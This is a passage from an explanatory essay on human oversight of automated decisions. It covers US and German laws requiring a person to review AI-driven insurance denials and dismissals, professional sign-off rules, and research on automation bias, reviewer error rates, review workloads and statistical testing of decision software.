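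German tax offices can issue assessments without an official looking at the return, but the return has a text field for anything the taxpayer thinks needs individual attention. If she uses it, an official has to review that point. She therefore gets human review before any decision goes against her, which neither Article 22 nor the new British rule guarantees. A similar field in the insurer's request form would have let the stroke patient's therapist mention that the patient had begun to walk.

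### Two California laws

California's SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

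The human may corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse packer for fourteen late starts, all recorded by a faulty badge reader. A manager who checks the badge log will find the same late starts and confirm the dismissal. An earlier draft, summarised in an analysis by the California Legislature, required "an independent investigation", which might have included asking the packer. The final law allows the manager to use witness interviews and supervisors' evaluations, but does not require them.

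The law does not define "primarily relies" either, so a manager could say that the software's score was only one of five factors. But once someone shows that the employer used the system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps an employee who knows about the software. However, the employer has to send the written notice, which must give a human contact, only if it primarily relied on the system. An employer that wrongly believes it didn't primarily rely on the system will send no notice, and the packer may never learn that software was involved.

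The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a review costs $50 and the state punishes one violation in twenty, skipping the review costs an average of $25 in penalties. A civil action can also lead to punitive damages, which would raise that average. Legislators removed a clause that would have let employees sue for damages themselves, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

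Many employers will also have to follow the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions, which SB 947 leaves in force. Their test of human involvement is clearer, requiring that the person know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only compared the recommendation with the badge log would probably fail this test if the packer had already complained about the badge reader.

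California also enacted AB 1979, on AI in medical care, on 30 September. The California Nurses Association, whose members have an interest in keeping clinical work for licensed people, sponsored the bill. Legislators weakened its central requirement before passing it. The April draft, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), prohibited clinical decisions based solely on an AI system's output and required a licensed professional who approved such a decision to exercise independent judgment. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment.

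If a doctor accepts every recommendation because she trusts the software, her hospital has arguably still done all that the law requires, because she remains able to reject them. If the hospital gives her forty seconds for each patient, she could argue that it has taken that ability away, but AB 1979 sets no minimum review time to support her. But it does prohibit hospitals from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people.

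### Denials need a person, but approvals often don't

American health insurance laws closely follow the insurer's division between the knee scan and the rehabilitation stay. In 2026 seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions, and six others already had them, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The most explicit is the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139*, which lets AI assist with "expedited approvals" but bars insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary solely on an AI system's output. A clinician competent in the specific medical issues must review and approve the denial.

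The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* bars an AI system from issuing an adverse decision until a qualified person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer" participates. The bill's sponsor, a state senator and doctor, said in WGAU's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions* that insurers can use AI, but that "there has to be a human in the process" when they deny treatment.

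The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". An earlier version would have banned AI from denying care. The final version doesn't mention AI, so the rule against relying solely on a recommendation applies whether it comes from a nurse or from software.

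National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes similar laws in Iowa, Utah and Washington. All three states require a human reviewer for denials, but they set different requirements for that reviewer.

| State | Applies from | What a person must do before a denial on medical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Evaluate the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances |
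| Arizona | After 30 June 2026 | Review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | Make the decision as a qualified reviewer or clinical peer |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Exercise independent medical judgment |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Review and approve the denial as a competent clinician, with a review of the plan's terms |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | Conduct a review in which a clinical peer participates |

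A requirement to use independent judgment is hard to enforce, even though it sounds the strictest, because the judgment happens in the reviewer's head. A regulator can more easily find out whether she opened the patient's history, so Washington's list may protect the stroke patient better. But a reviewer might still claim that reading an AI system's summary counts as reviewing the history. The Arizona, Colorado and Georgia laws set no minimum time for a review. Iowa also covers decisions to delay or downgrade a request, which can harm a patient as much as a denial.

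Colorado's law requires a person because, according to its opening declaration, AI cannot comprehend "grief, fear, hope" and accountable clinicians should make the decisions, particularly decisions to deny care. In practice, the law requires a competent check and someone to answer for the result, but it doesn't require the clinician to speak to the patient or hear her objection. Insurers must also keep audit logs and periodically review the system's performance, so the law combines approval of each denial with oversight of the system as a whole.

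Requiring a signature on approvals could also reduce medical errors, but an insurer already has a motive to look for those errors because it loses money when it approves unnecessary care. It usually saves money when it wrongly denies care, at least until somebody appeals. So a legislature that wants both kinds of error checked has more reason to require a check on denials.

When software approves the scan, the patient's own doctor is also already accountable for having requested it. That doctor is licensed and has probably met the patient. Denying the rehabilitation stay overrules such a doctor, and Georgia's "clinical peer" requirement ensures that only another clinician can do so.

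German data protection law has the same asymmetry for insurance. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the customer's request. If they apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, they can also refuse part of a claim automatically, but the customer must then be able to obtain human intervention.

Other rules require a person even when the decision is favourable. A licensed person generally has to authorise a prescription, even though patients usually want the drugs they are prescribed. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026), another Colorado law, HB26-1195, prohibits mental health professionals from letting AI generate treatment recommendations without professional review, whether or not the client would welcome them. A developer welcomes an engineer's seal on the drawings for a new bridge, but the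 people who will drive over it have no say in the decision. American licensing boards also prohibit engineers from sealing work they did not prepare or supervise, a practice the boards call "plan stamping".

These rules suggest that an unfavourable result is only one reason to require a signature. Lawmakers seem to require one when a mistake would affect someone who can't easily detect it and no other qualified person has already taken responsibility for the decision. A patient can't easily judge a prescription, and a driver can't inspect a bridge. The knee scan differs from both because the treating doctor has already taken responsibility for it.

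American credit law is an exception. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific main reasons or let her request them, but no person has to approve the refusal. Lenders used scoring formulas long before modern AI, and Congress chose to require reasons instead of a reviewer. Mistakes harm borrowers too, so whether a human is required depends partly on the field's history, such as whether it already had licensed professionals who could sign, as medicine did.

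### Professional signatures and what they change

Under professional rules, a signature usually certifies what the signer has done. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every court filing. By filing it, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. A judge can sanction her if this is false. The rule doesn't mention AI, but she certifies the same things whether a junior colleague or a chatbot found the cases.

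*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) became the best-known test of these rules. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it returned court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He held LoDuca responsible even though LoDuca explained that he had trusted Schwartz.

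Lawyers have continued to file invented citations despite the publicity. By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, though many came from people without lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers enough. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. The list doesn't count the lawyers who now check every citation because of *Mata*, so it is weak evidence against signatures in general. But it shows that people sometimes fail to check even when they have a personal duty to do so, face a real risk of punishment and could find the error in minutes.

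The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed a similar duty on company executives after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company must certify that they have reviewed its financial reports and know of no material falsehood in them. They must also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. No chief executive can check millions of transactions, so this certification depends on system approval. The chief executive vouches for the controls as well as the accounts, much as a senior manager at the insurer could vouch for its software without reading each denial.

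The threat of prison for certifying a false financial report may be less certain than it sounds. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the report was false, which gives a dishonest executive a reason to avoid finding out whether it is accurate.

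Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies did less to improve their reported profits through accounting estimates but more through real business choices, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives could certify those profits truthfully because the sales had happened. This fits the idea that people became more careful about what they signed, but the act also introduced a new audit regulator and stricter audits, so certification may explain only part of the change.

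Audits offer a better test, because some countries added a person's name and changed little else. An audit firm signs an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair, and the UK began requiring the partner in charge to sign in their own name as well. Carcello and Li (2013) found that companies then made fewer suspicious accounting adjustments and auditors expressed reservations more often, both signs of better audits. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners did more work or wanted payment for the extra risk.

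Researchers found little or no improvement elsewhere. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no evidence of better audits after the Netherlands adopted a similar rule. In the United States, firms have had to disclose the partner's name in a separate form since 2017, but they still sign the opinion in the firm's name. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that this changed the quality of audits. The American result may be due to disclosure affecting partners less than signing the opinion would, but the Dutch result counts against that explanation. American partners also already faced inspections and lawsuits, so disclosure may have added little to their risk.

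## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A law that requires a physician to review every denial protects patients only if the physician catches the wrong denials without overturning the right ones. To stop the stroke patient's denial, the insurer's physician would have to suspect that the AI system's summary had left something out. She would then need evidence from outside the summary, time to read it, and the freedom to overrule the system. For each of these requirements, researchers and reporters have found reviewers who didn't meet it.

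### Where a review breaks down

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why even noticing an error is hard. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the automation. Bainbridge cited research which found that even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happens. She added that a computer may weigh more information than a person can follow, so the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, as a denial based on an incomplete summary does.

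People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If an insurer improves its software, its physicians may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

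Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated aids, makes reviewers more likely to miss errors. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time. Students with the same instruments but no aid missed it 3 percent of the time.

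Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These numbers don't carry over to practice, because no hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong so often. But the radiologists could check each suggestion against the image, while a physician who reads only a summary has nothing to check it against.

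Many AI products now show their sources, but a reviewer who checks them can still give up a correct answer for a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. When the physician had been right and the AI system was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

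The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. Removing the sources would have a drawback, because sources that seemed supportive also made physicians more willing to adopt the system's answer when it was right. The problem is that the system chose the evidence for its own answer. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

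A reviewer with good evidence still needs time to read it. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for tests and procedures the company would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis. The system passed these claims to company doctors, who signed denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

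Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The timing matters because these patients had already received their tests, but a denied claim can still leave a patient with a bill. A reviewer also cannot open a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

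Finally, a reviewer who finds an error must be free to act on it. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had told employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. If STAT's account is right, an employee who gave the stroke patient three more weeks would have risked missing her own target. The referee in Nevada faces similar but milder pressure, because disagreeing with an AI tool leads to an investigation.

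Some reviewers resist such pressure. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of workers who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

### When a review adds errors

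A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the overall result worse, because she will also overturn some correct decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2 percent are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 percent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 1 percent of the correct ones. She removes 80 of the 200 errors but adds 98 new ones, which leaves 218. If 5 percent of the system's decisions are wrong, the same reviewer cuts the errors from 500 to 395.

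| Share of the system's decisions that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |
| 2 percent | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| 5 percent | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |

As before, let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Dividing both sides by *e* × *f* gives

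*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer's catch rate divided by her false-overturn rate exceeds the ratio of correct to wrong decisions. This reviewer's catch rate is 40 times her false-overturn rate. The ratio of correct to wrong decisions is 49 when 2 percent of decisions are wrong and 19 when 5 percent are, and she breaks even at an error rate of about 2.4 percent. The table assumes that she catches the same share of errors however rare they become, which favors her. If she caught only 20 percent of errors when 1 percent of decisions were wrong, she would leave 179 errors instead of 159.

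This calculation counts all errors equally, which is often wrong for denials. At an error rate of 2 percent, she reverses 80 wrongful denials and grants 98 requests that the insurer's criteria don't support. Anyone who thinks a wrongful denial is even a quarter worse than a wrongful approval should want to keep her. The calculation is a better argument against review where the two kinds of error do similar harm, as when a bank's reviewer checks which of two departments should handle a complaint.

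Few studies report both how often reviewers catch an AI system's errors and how often they wrongly overturn its right answers, but both rates can be calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues give. The system was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34 percent. In the 644 cases where the system was right, they ended with a wrong answer 67 times, a false-overturn rate of 10 percent. Their catch rate was about three times their false-overturn rate, but the system was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so they overturned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. The physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with the system's help, while the system alone would have made 92.

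The physicians in this experiment did much better with the AI system than without it, but no better than the system did alone. However, they were answering multiple-choice questions from public collections, with no patient to examine and no one to harm by making a mistake. The system also ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind the best ones of 2026. Physicians reviewing a stronger model would have fewer errors to find, so they would have to overturn even fewer correct answers for their review to improve accuracy.

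### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things, such as text. They also did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI system, and worse when the system was more accurate, which is when institutions have the most reason to use it.

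Trials with clinicians and newer models have mostly agreed. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it gained little of the benefit it could have provided. *AI Consilium* identifies the model as GPT-4 and describes two later trials. In the first, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform the model alone. In the second, by Everett and colleagues (2026), clinicians did better than colleagues with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's opinion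 before or after forming their own, but again did not clearly outperform the AI.

Clinicians thus seem to have become better at using AI since 2024, or the models have become easier to use, but it is still hard to show that a clinician improves on the AI's own answer. This may be partly because the trials use written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided what to include. A physician's greatest advantage may be noticing what the text leaves out, and these trials give her little chance to do that.

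*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which physicians who had received AI training could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six diagnostic cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, this group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given error-free suggestions.

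AI-Rx attributes this gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice, so some of the gap may exist because the second group got less help rather than because errors misled it. The trial also doesn't show that either group would have done better without AI. It does suggest that training and the freedom to reject suggestions are not enough to protect physicians from bad ones.

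Experiments in which researchers plant errors may exaggerate the danger in ordinary clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes from consultations that involved a chatbot's assessment with notes from consultations that didn't. A statistical classifier could distinguish the two sets barely better than chance, and they didn't differ detectably in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. The physicians evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error in one.

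### Judges and admissions officers

Outside medicine, experienced reviewers often give an algorithm little weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field trial to randomise whether judges saw an algorithm's assessment. Judges followed its recommendations on pretrial release 70 percent of the time, but their error rates in the 1,891 cases did not differ significantly with or without the assessment. They probably already agreed with most of the recommendations. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on sentences declined over time, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools.

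Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and estimated that about nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges seemed to pay attention to aggravating circumstances, such as violence against an adult, that the algorithm's inputs didn't include. The less successful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. If a court required human review of every recommendation, both kinds of judge would review them.

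Lee and colleagues found an even weaker response to an algorithm in the admissions office of a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. When officers saw the higher of an applicant's two scores, the applicant's chance of admission was only 0.42 percentage points higher than when they saw the lower one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

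The result is less decisive than it sounds because the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of the applicants with differing scores got in, so an effect of that size would raise such an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment also couldn't test whether officers caught errors, because there is no agreed right answer about who deserves a place.

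But the officers' situation differed from the radiologists'. The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the models had no access to the letters. The score was meant to help them decide which applications to read early, and it didn't propose a decision they could simply accept. The insurer's physician, who opens a case and sees the word "deny" above a summary, is in a position much more like the radiologists'.

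Ben Green took a harsher view of human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably do the checking the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and leave front-line staff to take the blame. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. Other evidence supports his call for testing more than his pessimism about reviewers. Child-welfare workers did catch bad scores, and about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm, but nobody could have known which reviewers would succeed without measuring their results.

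### When there is more to review than people can read

Most experiments give each reviewer a fixed number of cases, but in a workplace AI can increase that number. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to code that colleagues can review before it joins the product. The company reached the target after ten months.

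By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on about 21 percent of pull requests, down from about 39 percent. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half of a much larger total.

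These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Each person could apparently review only a fairly constant number carefully, and the company met the extra demand with quick approvals and machine review.

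He and colleagues found no sudden decline in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human comments may never have prevented many reversals. But these measures miss service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take years to show. The company had generous budgets and many new projects, so other companies could fare worse.

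Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at a single company, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight of AI agents. The developers had difficulty reviewing the agents' code, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

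In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) suggest that the whole economy may come to resemble this company. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company that uses such work without checking it keeps the savings, while customers and the public bear much of the risk, so competition pushes companies to stop checking.

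The model also predicts a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work. A physician who can spot a bad summary, for example, probably learned to do so by reading hundreds of complete records as a trainee. If AI does the routine work, fewer junior staff become experts, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". Meanwhile, senior experts record what they know in forms that companies can use to train AI systems, which helps companies replace them.

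Much of this follows from assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that verification will stay tied to human time, but the gap need not widen if tests or AI checkers greatly reduce the human time needed. They reply that AI systems that check each other may miss the same errors. They also assume that people acquire expertise mainly through routine work, though they expect simulated practice with AI to speed up learning. And companies gain from unchecked work only as long as the law lets them avoid paying for the harm it causes.

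The best evidence for a missing junior loop is a fall of around 16 percent in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, a figure Murray cites in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. Fewer beginners now could mean fewer experts in ten years, but nobody has yet observed a drop in experts. The company where Murray and his colleagues work even enlarged its pool of reviewers, though its output grew much faster.

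Experts can also lose skill. Bainbridge warned that an operator who takes over only when the automation fails will be out of practice when she most needs skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found possible signs of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign AI at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for part of the decline.

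Most trials of algorithmic assistance can't detect how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. People may come to trust the algorithm too much, tire of its alerts, or learn when it is wrong. An insurer's physician reaches her thousandth case within a few weeks, and a trial that averages over her first few dozen gives little evidence of how she will decide by then.

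### Remedies that researchers have tested

Attempts to help people rely on AI only when it is right have a mediocre record. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured such reliance directly. The interventions tested helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, so even the successes may not apply to physicians or judges.

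The most obvious remedy is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they simply received it with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgment first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. Deciding first gives a reviewer her own opinion but doesn't help her judge when to keep it. It also takes about as long as doing the job without AI, which removes much of the reason for buying the software.

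When real errors are rare, planting artificial ones gives reviewers more to find. Airport scanners insert artificial images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and lets supervisors see what each one misses. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. In a simulated control room, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to failures of an automated aid. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, but were about as likely as the others to follow it when it was wrong.

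Seeded errors may be most useful for measuring how well reviewers perform. An insurer could mix old denials, some known to be wrong and others known to be right, into each physician's queue and remove them before any letter goes out. It could then measure how often she catches wrong denials and how often she overturns correct ones. The insurer needs both rates to tell whether her review reduces errors. The results would also expose a physician who approves every denial in a second or two.

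In selective review, people check only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer can identify 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions that contain 120 of the 200 errors. The reviewer from the earlier example catches 48 of those errors and overturns 9 correct decisions, which leaves 161 errors. That is fewer than the 218 left when she reviewed everything, and it takes a tenth of the work. The gain depends on how well the insurer picks the cases. If an AI system omits page 31 and gives no sign of uncertainty, it won't flag the stroke patient's denial, so the insurer would also need to review a random sample of the remaining decisions.

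A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women provides the best evidence for this approach. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person still read every image. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this reduced the reading workload by 44 percent and increased the number of cancers found by 29 percent, without a significant rise in false alarms. The radiologists could also see the software's risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, so the extra detections can't be attributed entirely to better allocation of their time.

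Regulators limited reviewers' workloads before AI was widely used. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers in cervical smears, the United States capped the number of slides one person may screen at 100 in 24 hours. Laboratories must also rescreen at least a tenth of the slides their staff judged normal. Both rules took effect alongside other reforms, so it is hard to say how many more cancers have been caught because of the cap. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence. In their online experiment, people who had a few more seconds for each decision were less likely to stick to an AI system's wrong prediction.

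Capping the number of denials each physician reviews would be expensive for the insurer. A physician who needs ten minutes to read a record properly can review 48 denials in an eight-hour day, while one who signs 60 an hour gets through 480. The insurer would have to hire ten times as many physicians or find a way to send them only a tenth of the cases.

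## How automated assurance works and where it fails

If an insurer's physicians read only a tenth of its denials, the insurer needs another way to show that the rest are safe to send. It can test its software on old cases, prove facts about the software mathematically, have a second AI system check each decision, or hire an outside auditor. Each method requires different material and leaves people with different questions to answer.

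| Method | What goes in | What a clean result establishes | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | Representative cases with known right answers | The failure rate on such cases is probably below some limit | What counts as a failure, and how many are acceptable |
| Formal proof | A precise statement and a proof in a formal language | The statement follows from its definitions and assumptions | Whether the statement means what people wanted |
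| AI checkers | A decision, the evidence for it and instructions | The checker found no error | What the checker sees, and what happens when it objects |
| Third-party audit | Records, test results and access to staff and software | The organisation met the auditor's criteria at the time | The criteria, the auditor and who pays |

### Statistical testing

Suppose the insurer's software makes no mistakes on 10,000 old requests. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because software that fails once in 20,000 cases would pass the same test about 60 percent of the time. The test result is useful for estimating how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

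If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the limit where this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After 10,000 cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. To show that the software fails less than once in 100,000 cases, the insurer needs about 300,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in *n* cases raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer would then need about 474,000 cases.

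Somebody also has to know the right answer in every case. A physician who reads 48 records each working day would need about 28 years to read 300,000. She would also make more than one mistake per 100,000 records, so the insurer couldn't tell the software's rare failures from hers. The rule works best for failures that nobody can miss, such as a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

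The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of those the software will handle. Suppose the software wrongly denies 1 in 1,000 requests for rehabilitation after a stroke and makes no other mistakes. If stroke requests are 1 percent of the total, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the insurer then signs a contract with a chain of rehabilitation hospitals and stroke requests rise to 20 percent of the total, the overall failure rate becomes 1 in 5,000, even though the software is the same. Even a test of 300,000 cases with no failures would have included only about 3,000 stroke patients, enough to show only that the failure rate for them was below 1 in 1,000.

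An update to the AI model also weakens the evidence, because the clean cases came from the old version. The insurer can recover some of that evidence by running the new version on the same requests. If the two versions disagree on 900 of 300,000, physicians need to reread only those 900. But if the developer repeatedly adjusts the software until it passes the same set of requests, passing becomes weaker evidence that it will handle new requests correctly. The insurer also has to know about the update, and it may not if it rents the model from another company.

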